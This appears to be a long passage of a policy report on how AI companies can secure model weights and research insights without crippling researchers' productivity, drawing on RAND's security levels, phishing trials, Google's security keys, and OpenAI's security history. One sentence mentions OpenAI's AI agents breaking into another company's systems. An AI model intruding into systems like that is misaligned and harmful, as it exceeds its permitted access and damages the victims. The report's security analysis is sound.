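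Los Alamos could also afford to stop work. It competed with other laboratories for contracts and talent, but it had no commercial rival that could take its customers. The government agreed to reimburse almost all the costs of the stand-down, disputing only $14.3 million. An AI company that halted most of its research for months would bear the loss itself while its competitors released new models, so its managers would be under far more pressure to restart early or not to stop at all.

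A nuclear weapons designer who disliked the rules had very few other places in the United States to do the same work, and the same department oversaw those too. AI researchers have more choice of employer, so a company that imposed security on this scale would probably lose more of them than Los Alamos did.

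## RAND's security levels and their cost to researchers

Congress could impose security rules on the weapons laboratories, but AI companies mostly have to decide for themselves how strict to be. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a company wants to keep out, and lists the measures needed for each. These range from ordinary office precautions at SL1 to armed guards and computers that no one may use alone at SL5.

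### How the experts set the levels

RAND interviewed 32 people according to the study's method chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, two were experts on insider threats, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations. The other 14 were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Junior researchers, who would have to follow the rules most often, were not among the groups interviewed.

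RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and compiled 38 methods of stealing weights. The experts then scored how likely an attacker from each class was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. A score of 1 meant a chance of up to 20 percent, and a score of 5 meant more than 80 percent. The published scores are rough averages, because most experts commented on only a minority of the methods and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers.

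RAND assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose matching class of attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters. Bribery, for example, scored 1 for the two weakest classes but 4 for the third, which includes criminal syndicates, so programmes against insider threats begin at SL3. Planting a trained candidate in the company scored 1 for the first three classes and 3 for the fourth, which includes many intelligence agencies, so vetting modelled on government programmes begins at SL4. RAND revised the lists in several rounds with the experts, so the scores guided the choice of level but did not determine it.

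The interviewers also asked which measures were worth their drawbacks, including the harm to productivity. But RAND published scores only for attacks, not for these drawbacks. A company can use the study to see which attack a measure is meant to stop, but has to find out for itself how much of its researchers' time the measure will take.

### What staff would notice at each level

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

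| Level | Attackers to keep out | Main changes for staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Individual accounts and devices, a second login step, basic training for new employees |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, regular training, test phishing emails, strict rules for remote work |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces, caps on access, background checks, monitoring |
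| SL4 | Leading state agencies in most of their standard operations | No phones near the weights, integrity tests, waiting periods for code changes, a security veto |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Supervised work on isolated computers, no exceptions in emergencies |

At SL2, RAND wants managers to publicly support a security mindset. This takes little effort, but it may not achieve much if managers still judge staff only by output.

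Staff who work with the weights at SL2 also have to confirm their identity with a physical security key, either for every action or whenever a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last check. Touching the key takes only a few seconds, but doing it repeatedly could annoy someone who works with the weights all day.

Some of the SL2 rules look outdated. RAND's examples of strong password rules include changing passwords every several months, although Adams and Sasse found in 1999 that forced changes backfire. RAND's study also cites a Keeper Security survey in which 57 percent of employees wrote passwords on sticky notes. A company that already uses physical security keys could probably drop the forced changes and save its employees' patience for more useful measures.

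At SL3, the company checks the background of every employee and, every six months, screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It tells staff that it monitors their use of the weights. It also gives them an easy way to report a security risk to its leaders and promises to investigate. Investigating matters as much as the reporting channel, because people who get no answer have little reason to report again.

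RAND justifies the reporting programme by citing a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That is a good reason to encourage reports, but it doesn't establish Nevo's claim that somebody nearby usually suspects. The true share may be higher, since some people may have noticed something and never said so.

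RAND also says a company may warn employees that it will aggressively prosecute tampering with sensitive files, even when the cause is negligence. This could backfire, because a researcher who has carelessly copied the weights needs to tell the security team at once, and the threat of prosecution is a reason to keep quiet. At Los Alamos, employees falsified records to hide an inventory mistake. RAND has a better rule for lost laptops and phones at SL2, where it wants reporting to be very easy and free of blame.

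How quickly approvals and reviews get done also depends on how many people are available to do them. RAND wants an SL3 security team to have at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. A company with 2,000 employees would need 100. With a smaller team, researchers would probably wait longer for a decision, even if the rule itself were reasonable.

SL4 includes occasional integrity tests. RAND acknowledges that it is unclear how well such tests predict misconduct, but says that some forms deter it. The National Research Council had said much the same about the polygraph. An AI company that uses these tests for deterrence should at least not treat a bad result as proof of disloyalty.

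Research software would also have to change at SL4. Only approved programs may run on devices with access to the weights, and RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so much outside code. Securing them or building its own would take the company a very large effort. The company would also delay changes to the code that controls access to the weights, for example by at least 24 hours, so that several people had time to spot a malicious one.

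At SL4, the security team does not have to yield to developers, product managers, company leaders or users. RAND calls this "unreasonable" power, and it includes a veto over decisions about networks, products and the work environment. A veto stops managers from waiving a rule whenever a release is late, but it also lets the security team take up researchers' time without having to justify it. Security officials at the National Reconnaissance Office had only a vote, so they needed to persuade others. A company that grants a veto needs some other way for researchers to get a bad rule changed.

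Researchers may find it hard even to discuss the rules, because at SL4 many details of how the company protects the weights become sensitive, and most employees cannot see some of the monitoring systems. The company can keep the design of its alarms secret and still explain what they are for, so staff do not have to guess at the threats.

RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected companies to need help from national security agencies. Companies would keep the weights on a network with no outside connections, except in production systems that serve users, and researchers would have to access that network in person. If someone lost a key, the data it protected would be gone for good.

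### Copies, emergencies and training

Several of the attacks RAND lists depend on the kind of shortcut that office workers and clinicians take. In one, the attacker steals an extra copy of the weights that is less well protected than the original. A researcher may make a temporary copy and forget about it, or training may leave files on a server that the security team does not know about. The study has no AI example, but it cites an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs who kept records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel on a laptop that was later stolen.

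At SL2, researchers may copy weights to another server if it meets the same security requirements, and the security team either blocks other copies or regularly searches for them. At SL3, researchers can no longer make extra copies themselves. A company should make its approved servers fast before it bans the alternatives.

Emergency access is another weak point. Experts told RAND that even well-defended systems may let certain people, such as lawyers or infrastructure engineers, reach all the encryption keys in a crisis. Some systems for multi-party authorization also let a person skip the second approval when a change is urgent, and RAND wants companies to remove that option. An attacker might even cause a breakdown, expecting staff to drop a defence as they rush to restore the service. RAND therefore allows no exceptions at SL5, even when a system is down. The rule is sound, but it hinders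 staff most when they are under the greatest pressure and least willing to put up with it.

Even organisations with strict security make mistakes. One expert told RAND that secret government networks, which should have no contact with the internet, had about 300 unintended communications a year. These networks run automatic tests for such failures. An AI company that relied on staff to report mistakes would probably have found fewer.

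SL1 to SL3 all include staff training. New employees learn the basics at SL1. At SL2, everyone has regular sessions, and people who configure the systems that store weights get extra instruction. The security team also sends fake phishing emails to find and teach employees who fall for them. At SL3, employees learn to recognise when a recruiter may be approaching them. This is probably the best use of their training time, since software cannot detect whether someone they befriended at a conference is a spy.

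### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and argued over details at SL3. At the top of the scale, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states when they made a theft their top priority. If either group is right, there is little reason to make researchers work under SL5 rules. RAND took the middle position that stronger measures help but cannot guarantee success.

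Experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures likely to do significant harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. Their estimates of how useful, necessary or costly these measures would be varied widely. RAND reports no trials that could have settled the disagreement. Cost estimates for the Los Alamos stand-down differed by a factor of three, even though it had actually taken place.

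How many people should have access to the weights was also disputed. At SL3, RAND set a different cap for each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights if the data they can take out is limited. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 may make copies. The study does not derive these numbers from a calculation. Because the caps are fixed, they would be tighter for a company with 1,000 researchers than for one with 200.

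Nevo's calculation shows why it makes sense to separate the kinds of access. If 100 people could each copy the whole file, and the company were 98 percent sure that each would not leak it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87 percent. Someone who can only run code under an output limit cannot copy the whole file, so the company can give this access to more people than it could safely allow to make copies.

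The experts also disagreed about output limits. Some said that limits barely affect research and others that limits cripple it, but they may have had different limits in mind. Much depends on the size of the limit, and RAND's examples differ widely. One would keep the combined output of all users below 1 percent of the weights' size each year, or 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. The other would allow each of 50 researchers one gigabyte a month, or 600 gigabytes a year in total. If the 50 researchers shared the smaller allowance, each would get about 17 megabytes a month.

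The larger allowance is easier to work with but protects much less. A company that chose it would have to rely on monitoring to notice when many accounts were using their full quotas.

### How restricted interfaces ease the trade-off

RAND argues that better interfaces can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. Once researchers can use the weights without being able to copy them, the company can decide how much freedom each kind of research needs instead of shutting people out altogether.

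Text queries and the fine-tuning functions cover much of the work. Researchers who study the network's inner workings need more freedom because they often write new code for each experiment. They can run that code under an output limit, or use an isolated computer in a room where they may do anything with the weights but cannot bring in or take out a storage device. RAND thinks the room is promising for the most flexible work, but it costs more and is harder to provide for many people.

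But the interface has to change as the research does. RAND wants the code that touches the weights to be simple and to use as little outside software as possible, so a new kind of experiment may need a new function and another security review. A researcher whose experiment the interface doesn't support will be in much the same position as the office worker who had no encrypted memory stick. The company needs engineers who can add functions quickly, and it should count their salaries as part of the cost of security.

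The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is important. With this technique, a protected part of the hardware decrypts the weights and uses them without exposing them to the rest of the machine. In RAND's design, this part runs only code the company has already audited and outputs only the model's response. That suits a model that answers customers, and most staff who use the model in the same way would notice little difference. It suits a researcher who rewrites code every day much less. In mid-2024, RAND did not consider the technique ready for production use.

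### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. These insights can be worth as much to a thief as a finished model. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance, so stolen techniques could save a competitor years of work.

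The paper identifies 44 ways for an attacker to obtain an insight. A useful idea may be short enough to explain in conversation, and it exists in code, documents, messages and people's memories. An output limit that would delay the theft of a terabyte of weights by decades would not stop someone from leaking an idea in a sentence. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit human and organisational weaknesses, but in the 2024 study bribery scored 1 for the two weakest classes of attacker. The difference is plausible because an attacker can overhear a careless remark without bribing anyone.

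The paper's main defence is compartmentalization, which reduces how many places hold an insight and how many people know all of it. The first two levels add little to normal good practice. At the third, the company formally classifies its information, divides its networks and runs an insider-threat programme. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could manage this and still be recognisable as a company. The top two levels involve shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The long procedure that the fictional Dr Chen faced belongs to the highest level.

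Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these top levels to cause more tension between security and productivity than the same levels do for weights, because the restrictions have to cover so much of people's daily work. A restricted interface lets researchers use the weights without having a copy, but there is no equivalent for ideas, because researchers have to know an idea to build on it. Compartmentalization therefore takes away some of what people need for their work, and Oppenheimer's argument for free discussion at Los Alamos applies directly.

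A company can set different security levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. But it cannot protect its insights while neglecting its weights, because a stolen model can reveal some of the techniques used to make it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the company must weigh each insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it.

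Protecting only a few insights would spare most researchers the extra restrictions, but the paper warns that this may not be enough, since important ideas spread so easily. The best candidates are probably techniques that few people need and that competitors are unlikely to discover soon. If half the company uses a technique every day, strictly limiting who can know about it would slow a lot of work, and it might still leak.

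### The 2026 standards and the companies' progress

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that AI data centres need security standards that are specific to their use, easy to update and "productivity-optimised". This makes saving researchers' time a design goal even at SL5, where RAND had expected the greatest sacrifices. It is not yet clear whether a data centre built this way can keep out a determined state and still be a good place to do research.

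SL3 is closer to what companies can do now. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) turns the level into 262 controls adapted from a US government catalogue. They address 31 highly feasible attack methods, and RAND designed them for companies to introduce step by step within six to 12 months. A company starting with none would have to add five to ten a week, although any leading AI company presumably already has many.

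The total is a poor measure of the burden on staff. Researchers may never notice a control that runs on a server, while a single new approval step can hold up their work for hours. A control that engineers can feasibly install may still be intolerable to the people who use it. The gradual schedule would help if the company checked how each group of controls affected people's work before adding the next, as Kirlappos and colleagues recommended. The company would also need a quick official way to grant exceptions, because people whose work does not fit a control will otherwise work around it.

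A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading AI companies broadly at SL3 and some of Anthropic's measures, including its limits on outgoing data, closer to SL4. It cites no audit, and its own examples cast some doubt on the rating, since a company can have some SL4 measures and still fall short of SL3 elsewhere. In April 2026, unauthorised people used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given to a contractor. Using a model is not the same as copying its weights, but at SL3 RAND expects any supplier who could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the company itself.

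*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies apply stronger security first to the riskiest models they use internally. Starting with a few models would affect fewer people and let the company find problems before it extends the rules. The paper also proposes surveying staff widely about what they want from a more secure workplace and how stricter rules would affect their work, then designing the controls around the answers.

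The riskiest internal models include versions without safeguards and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, both of which are common tools in safety research. Safety researchers would therefore be among the first to face the extra work of complying with new controls, and delays to their research could leave dangerous behaviour undiscovered for longer. They are also likely to understand why the weights need protection, so they would be good people to ask first about which controls they could work with.

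## Communication, incentives and easier tools

Security specialists recommend that companies ask staff which controls they could work with, explain the threat, reward careful behaviour, put security engineers in research teams and build faster tools. Researchers have run large trials of phishing training at ordinary employers, and Google measured the effects of changing how its staff log in. RAND, the British government's security advisers and OpenAI's Greg Brockman recommend several other practices without reporting a trial of them at an AI company.

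### Six official principles

In June 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Cyber security culture principles*, a set of six principles for organisations of all sizes. The principles describe a healthy culture and leave each organisation to work out how to build one. The NCSC's *The cyber security culture iceberg* (2025) summarises them on one page, and Computer Weekly's *NCSC sets out how to build cyber safe cultures* describes what managers would have to do.

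| Principle | What a company would do |
|---|---|
| Security supports the organisation's purpose | Provide an alternative before blocking a tool that staff rely on |
| People feel safe to speak up | Make it quick to report a problem, and never punish innocent mistakes |
| Security adapts to new risks | Introduce changes carefully and help staff deal with the effects |
| Social norms favour secure behaviour | Find out why people take a shortcut and deal with the cause |
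| Leaders take responsibility for the culture | Follow the rules themselves and discourage bad habits they have tolerated |
| Rules are clear and usable | Involve staff in writing rules, test them, and separate requirements from advice |

Computer Weekly illustrates the fourth principle with employees who take confidential files home on a memory stick. Telling them to stop will not work if their managers expect them to finish the job over the weekend. Similarly, researchers at an AI company might keep private copies of the weights because the shared servers are always full before a release. In that case, adding servers or delaying the release would help more than another reminder.

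In *Creating the right organisational culture for cyber security*, the post that launched the principles, Kate R admits that the profession is "still learning" how to change a culture. She cites NCSC research linking a healthy culture to people's ability to support security. The link is plausible, but it doesn't prove that a company can improve its security by working on its culture, because well-run organisations may have both a healthy culture and staff who are able to support security.

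### Explaining the threat

Most researchers never see an attempted theft, so a security team may hold briefings on real cases. Nevo described a case to Rodriguez and Harris that would suit an AI company. Attackers, probably working for Russian intelligence, hid a backdoor in updates from the software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them to spy on. Researchers who know this story have a reason to accept a review of outside software, even software from a supplier they trust.

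Briefings work less well when people can't act on them. Nevo also warned that anyone can buy a $180 charging cable that lets an attacker control the computer it is plugged into. He was sure that someone would use such a cable if an attacker left it on a shelf at a technology company, though he had seen no reports of this happening. A company that warns staff about these cables should also hand out cables it has checked, or staff will go on using whatever they find.

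In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman recommends tabletop exercises, in which teams talk through an imagined attack and decide how they would respond. He wrote the post in 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's systems. People have to do more in an exercise than in a talk, and they may discover that an emergency rule is unworkable while there is still time to change it. However, Brockman gives no results from such exercises, and a single one may have little effect a few months later.

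### What the phishing trials found

Researchers know more about phishing training than about any other way of teaching security. In its usual form, a company sends its staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who falls for one sees a page that explains the mistake. The idea is that people learn best just after making a mistake.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested phishing training for 15 months on more than 14,000 employees of a large company whose businesses include logistics and finance. Half were assigned to see a training page if they fell for a fake email. This group took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 in the group without training. The training apparently made people less careful. In a later questionnaire, 43 percent of those who remembered the page said seeing it made them feel safe. Some may have thought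 the company had just protected them from a real attack.

Phishing training helped slightly at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees through eight months of fake emails in 2023. They randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that saw only an error message. Trained employees fell for the emails 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The wording of the email mattered far more. In the control group, fewer than 2 percent clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password, but 31 percent clicked on a message about vacation policy.

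More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to fail a later test than those who did not, but this may be because careful people are more likely to finish lessons. Ho and colleagues found no benefit from the compulsory annual security course. Employees who had taken it in the past month failed about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year.

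Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, suggest why phishing training can help people who don't read it. They sent three fake emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland and interviewed 25 of them afterwards. Most interviewees who had seen the training page had ignored its contents. They already knew the signs of phishing, but had been busy or had too many emails. The researchers concluded that the page worked as a reminder. If so, the longer gaps between emails in the 2021 trial might explain why training did not help there, because people had time to forget.

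In the 2024 trial, a training page sent the next morning worked as well as one shown immediately. A company can therefore use less of its employees' compliance budget by delaying the training until a quieter moment.

In the 2021 trial, the company also put warnings on some of the fake emails. Employees who saw no warnings took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 for those who saw a short warning and 893 for those who saw a detailed one that also gave the reasons for suspicion. The difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant. But the company put warnings only on its own fake emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. Warnings would probably work less well if they also appeared on many harmless messages.

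An AI company could use the same approach by showing a one-line notice when a researcher is about to move data out of a protected network. This would probably do more than an annual lecture if the notice appeared only on unusual transfers. If it appeared on every transfer, researchers would soon click through it without reading it.

These results may not fully apply to AI researchers. Lain and colleagues were unsure whether their findings would hold at companies full of software specialists. Phishing catches people when they aren't paying attention, but a researcher who copies weights to a faster server usually does so on purpose. A reminder will not change that decision unless the researcher accepts the reason for the rule.

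### Reasons for rules, and leaders who follow them

Staff can apply a rule more sensibly if they know what it is for. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC wants employees to understand how their behaviour helps keep systems running and data available. For example, researchers may think it absurd that an output limit on a server holding weights applies to a graph, unless they have heard the reason. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the limit has to cover every kind of output, because a thief could process the weights until they no longer looked like weights.

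Writing down the reason for a rule also tests whether the rule is useful. If the security team cannot name an attack that the rule would stop or slow down, it should probably drop the rule. RAND's lists help with this because they match defences to methods of theft. The practice fails when the team gives the same vague reason for every rule, or when the true reason is secret. If the reason is secret, the company can at least let a few trusted researchers see the full explanation and tell their colleagues whether they found it convincing.

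Leaders also influence how much staff value a rule. The NCSC's *Cyber Security Board Toolkit* makes an organisation's board accountable for cyber risk, even when a contractor handles the work. The NCSC also wants senior managers to model secure behaviour. The evidence that this influences staff is indirect. Kirlappos and colleagues found that employees learn much of their security behaviour from their teams, so a manager's habits probably spread.

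A chief scientist who keeps a private copy of the weights teaches the whole research department that the rule against doing so is only for junior people. The copy is also a risk in itself, since a senior person's account is an obvious target. A leader who follows the rules in ordinary weeks but waives them before a release does similar harm, because staff learn that security matters only when nothing else is pressing.

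### Rewards and promotion

In their 2024 trial, Lain and colleagues promised some employees a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email. The 480 people who received only this promise reported no more emails than the 510 in the control group, and were no better at spotting the fake ones. Most interviewees thought the reward was unnecessary. One said, "I don't think you have to reward people for doing the right thing".

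This is good evidence against small prizes for a simple duty, but weaker evidence against rewards in general, because few of the interviewees remembered the offer and reporting an email takes only a moment. Researchers who spend two weeks moving their team's experiments to a safer server give up time they could have spent on a paper or a product, so they need to know that their manager will count the move as work.

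That is the case for including security in performance reviews and promotion. Kate R asks leaders to consider what they "choose to acknowledge and reward", which would cover both, though she doesn't say how. The main difficulty is choosing what to measure. If a company marks people down for each incident on their team, they have a reason to hide incidents, as the employees at Los Alamos hid a false inventory. Counting completed training courses would reward something that made no measurable difference at the Californian hospitals.

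It would be safer to give credit for work that others can check, such as removing old copies of the weights or building a tool that colleagues use. Managers could lose credit if they set deadlines that their teams can meet only by breaking the rules. Even this approach could turn into paperwork if everyone had to list a security achievement each year, so a company might first try it with managers of teams that handle weights.

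Nevo also wants to change the incentives of red teams, the groups that companies hire to try to break in. He told Rodriguez and Harris that a red team's pay should depend partly on whether it succeeds, and that it should have a reason to avoid detection. He thinks the team should be free to approach employees, within ethical limits. Staff who discover that a friendly stranger was a tester may feel tricked, so the company should tell them in advance that such tests happen, and use the results to fix weaknesses rather than to shame the people who were fooled.

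### Sanctions

The 2024 trial also tested a mild threat. Some employees who failed a first test received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. The table includes only people who entered their details on a fake website at least once.

| What employees received after a failure | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|
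| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email copied to manager | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The warning email reduced repeated failures, but fear of the manager may not have been the reason. The email both threatened people and informed them that they had failed, which the control group never learned. Lain and colleagues found no significant difference between the email and the training page in how often people entered their details again, and they attribute the effect of both to the reminder. Compulsory training after a second failure had no measurable benefit, but only about 20 people in the warning-only group failed a second time, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit.

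The company also detected every failure automatically, so employees could not avoid the warning by keeping quiet. Sanctions are more likely to backfire when the security team depends on people to report their own mistakes, so RAND's proposed threat to prosecute negligence could have that effect. An AI company could still reasonably punish someone who deliberately disables monitoring.

### Reporting without blame

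The NCSC's second principle asks for incident reviews that aim to learn rather than to blame, to make it easier for people to own up. In the 2021 trial, Lain and colleagues added a button to the company's email program that let about 21,000 employees easily report suspicious messages. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate for 15 months. About 10 percent of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour.

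In the last five months, employees also used the button to report 918 real phishing emails, which led the researchers to 252 large campaigns. Many reports were about harmless messages, but software sorted most of them. Of the 7,191 reports that were not about the fake emails, people had to decide on only 689, or about 1.5 a day.

Employees who received confirmation that they had reported a dangerous email went on to report more, but the confirmation may not be the reason. Someone who reports many messages is more likely to include a dangerous one, so the confirmation may have gone to people who were already keen to report.

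Getting people to report their own mistakes is harder. Only 6 percent of the employees who fell for a fake email and saw no training page reported it immediately afterwards. Many probably never realised their mistake, and others may have been embarrassed. For model weights, a company could provide one button for "I may have put something in the wrong place" and promise not to punish anyone who reports honestly and promptly. To be useful, the promise has to cover carelessness, but it should not protect someone who admits to a theft only because an investigator is about to discover it.

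### Security engineers, consultation and exceptions

The NCSC wants organisations to integrate security with their other functions. A lab could do this by placing a security engineer in each research team. The engineer sees which experiments a rule would break and can suggest a safe method before researchers improvise their own. The National Reconnaissance Office gave its security officials a similar role, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported no comparison with programmes that lacked such officials.

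Placing one security engineer in each of 20 research teams would use a fifth of the 100 security staff in RAND's SL3 benchmark for a company of 2,000. The engineers may also come to share their team's priorities and approve too much. To reduce that risk, they could report to the head of security and move to a new team every year or two, though each move would lose some of the knowledge that made them useful. Training a researcher on each team as a part-time security adviser would require fewer security staff, but the team's manager would have to allow time for it.

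Staff can also help to write the rules, as the NCSC recommends for people across an organisation. RAND's interviews are a small example of what this can achieve. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that some employees complained to the interviewers about having to use only pre-approved code, and RAND's study includes output limits as an alternative.

Consultation can fail if the security team asks only senior researchers, who no longer run many experiments, or asks after it has already bought the system. Researchers may also object to any rule that slows them down, even a useful one. The team should therefore ask which tasks a rule would disrupt and watch people do them, rather than ask whether they like the rule. It also has to tell people what it changed as a result.

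The NCSC also wants rules to have some flexibility. An AI company could set up an exception channel, a quick official way for staff to ask to use a different method. But a channel that approves everything would also help an attacker with a stolen account, so the riskiest requests need a second reviewer. Reviewers also need a short deadline and safe alternatives to offer, since a refusal alone leaves the researcher with the original problem.

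### Google's security keys

A security measure can save its users time. A security key is a small device that people touch to log in after entering their password. *Security Keys* (Czeskis and Schilder, 2016) describes its design, which protects users against phishing. With older systems, people enter a one-time code, which a fake website can pass on to the real one. A security key produces a different cryptographic response for each website, so a response obtained by a fake site does not work on the real one, even if the employee does not notice that the site is fake.

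Google gave security keys to more than 50,000 employees. In a two-day comparison, they logged in markedly faster than employees who still used one-time codes. Most had a tiny key that stayed in the computer and only needed a touch. Employees using codes, which mostly came from a similar USB device, had to select a box on the screen, touch the device and submit the form. About 3 percent of logins with codes failed, compared with none with keys.

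Requests for help rose slightly while Google introduced the keys, then fell. Throughout the period, employees needed more help with codes than with keys. Google's support staff estimated that the switch saved thousands of hours a year. The company spent more on hardware because it bought about two keys per employee, one for each computer, but it judged the time saved to be worth the expense.

Google began requiring the keys for all employees in early 2017. In July 2018 it told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that none of its more than 85,000 employees had since fallen victim to phishing on a work account. Its spokesperson referred to "no reported or confirmed account takeovers", so some may have gone unnoticed. The figure comes from Google and had no comparison group without keys. Still, the device's design gives good reason to expect a large effect, which the phishing courses lacked.

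The login comparison has weaknesses too. Google did not assign the devices at random, and people who log in often may have had more practice and more influence on the average. Most employees were replacing one USB device with another, so the change was small. If staff had used only a password, introducing keys would add a step.

This is the one practice with strong results from a company that also develops AI models. It protects accounts rather than weights, and it doesn't stop an employee who logs in properly from stealing a file. But it shows that staff can welcome a stricter measure if it is also quicker. Google received many unprompted compliments from staff who used it, which is unusual for a new security rule.

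### Tools that make weight security easier

An output limit could become more tolerable in the same way. Nevo suggested a limit of about 100 bits per second to Rodriguez and Harris. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte file through one account would take about 2,500 years, but sending a graph as a one-megabyte picture would also take more than 22 hours. Nevo's solution is to send only the data and have the researcher's own computer draw the graph. A graph with 100 points, at 64 bits each, would then arrive in about a minute. Someone has to build this tool before the limit starts, or researchers will have to wait 22 hours for each picture.

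Brockman wants AI tools to take over some of the security work in software development. An AI agent checks new code before it is merged into the company's software, and when it finds a real flaw, it also writes a fix and a test. He does not want to "simply produce more security findings" for people to check. This could save developers a lot of time, because a warning alone gives them another task.

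Brockman's evidence is thin. He says one of OpenAI's models found 13 problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes and took an hour to fix them, but a simple website is much easier to secure than a research network. OpenAI also sells such tools. An agent that raises many false alarms would waste developers' time, and one with broad access to code and servers gives attackers another account to misuse. Brockman advises companies to give agents read-only access at first and let a person make every decision until they trust the results.

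### One rule, introduced in two ways

The same rule can succeed or fail depending on how a company introduces it. Suppose an AI company lets staff use its model weights only on a central cluster, a group of servers that the security team controls. This is close to Nevo's first recommendation, to keep every copy of the weights in one managed system. He told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that AI companies were working towards this but had not fully achieved it. The figures that follow are invented.

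The company has 200 researchers, who each start three experiments a day. An experiment takes ten minutes to start on their own servers and 30 minutes on the new cluster, because the cluster's system reloads the weights each time. The cluster also lacks a debugging program that several teams rely on.

In the first version, the head of security announces the rule on a Friday and it takes effect on Monday. Each experiment now takes 20 minutes longer to start. With 600 experiments a day, that adds up to 200 hours of waiting, equal to a full working day for 25 people, though researchers can use some of that time for other tasks. The announcement says the change is "for security reasons" and names no one to contact for help.

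Most researchers move to the cluster. One team keeps its old copy of the weights to finish a paper, then goes on using it because nothing has happened. Another lets newcomers use the account of a colleague who still has access to an old server. The security team sees no new copies and reports that the rule is working. When it finds the old server two months later, it threatens to punish anyone else who has kept a copy, and the teams that still have copies hide them more carefully.

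In the second version, the security team blocks new copies at once but gives itself six weeks to move existing work. It explains that every extra copy is another place to defend, and that a forgotten one may be the easiest to steal. The chief scientist is the first to move their work. Security engineers sit with researchers from each team, and ten volunteers try the cluster for two weeks.

The trial shows that experiments start slowly on the cluster and that it lacks a debugging program researchers need. Engineers build a safe version of the program and keep a copy of the model loaded in the cluster's memory, which cuts the starting time to five minutes. Experiments now start five minutes sooner than they did on the researchers' own servers. This saves 50 hours a day across the company and gives researchers a reason to switch even if they aren't worried about theft.

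About 5 percent of experiments still don't fit the tools, so the exception channel receives 30 requests a day. If each takes 15 minutes to review, the company needs almost one full-time reviewer. The reviewer answers within two hours and can offer an isolated computer or help from an engineer, but never a private copy of the weights. When two-thirds of the requests involve the same kind of experiment, engineers add a function for it, and the number of requests falls to ten a day.

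During the last two weeks of the move, anyone can hand over an old copy without punishment. The security team then searches the company's servers for any copies that remain. A researcher who still hid a copy would have much less excuse than one who faced the Monday deadline.

The second version leaves the old copies exposed for six weeks and requires engineers to put off other work. If the company had evidence that a thief was already inside its network, it should shut down the old servers immediately and apologise for the disruption. It could still fix the cluster and open the exception channel as soon as possible, and tell staff when it expected the worst delays to end.

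A company could also use the move to test whether these practices work. It could randomly assign teams to move in the first three weeks or the last three, then compare how long their experiments take, how many exceptions they request and what researchers say in an anonymous survey. To separate the effect of consultation from that of the faster cluster, it could give every team the new tools but consult only some about the remaining rules. The security team should decide in advance what result would make it change the rule.

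## OpenAI before 2026: staff warnings and restricted projects

For years, OpenAI let many employees read code and research notes from projects they did not work on. It began to tighten security in 2024 and restricted access to its most valuable projects. The evidence for both periods comes mostly from current and former employees who spoke to journalists anonymously, and from OpenAI's replies.

### Warnings from before ChatGPT

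In November 2026, Reuters published an investigation of OpenAI's security, which NDTV also carried. Five people familiar with the matter said employees had raised concerns before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The employees went to senior executives and the board, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about these concerns.

| What people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters | OpenAI's reply |
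|---|---|
| Leaders heard the warnings but put competition first | It invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states |
| Anyone with access to the code could read details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work | Much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and the shared one does not contain the model weights |
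| A determined intruder could find crucial research notes on Slack and GitHub | It has restricted access to sensitive work |
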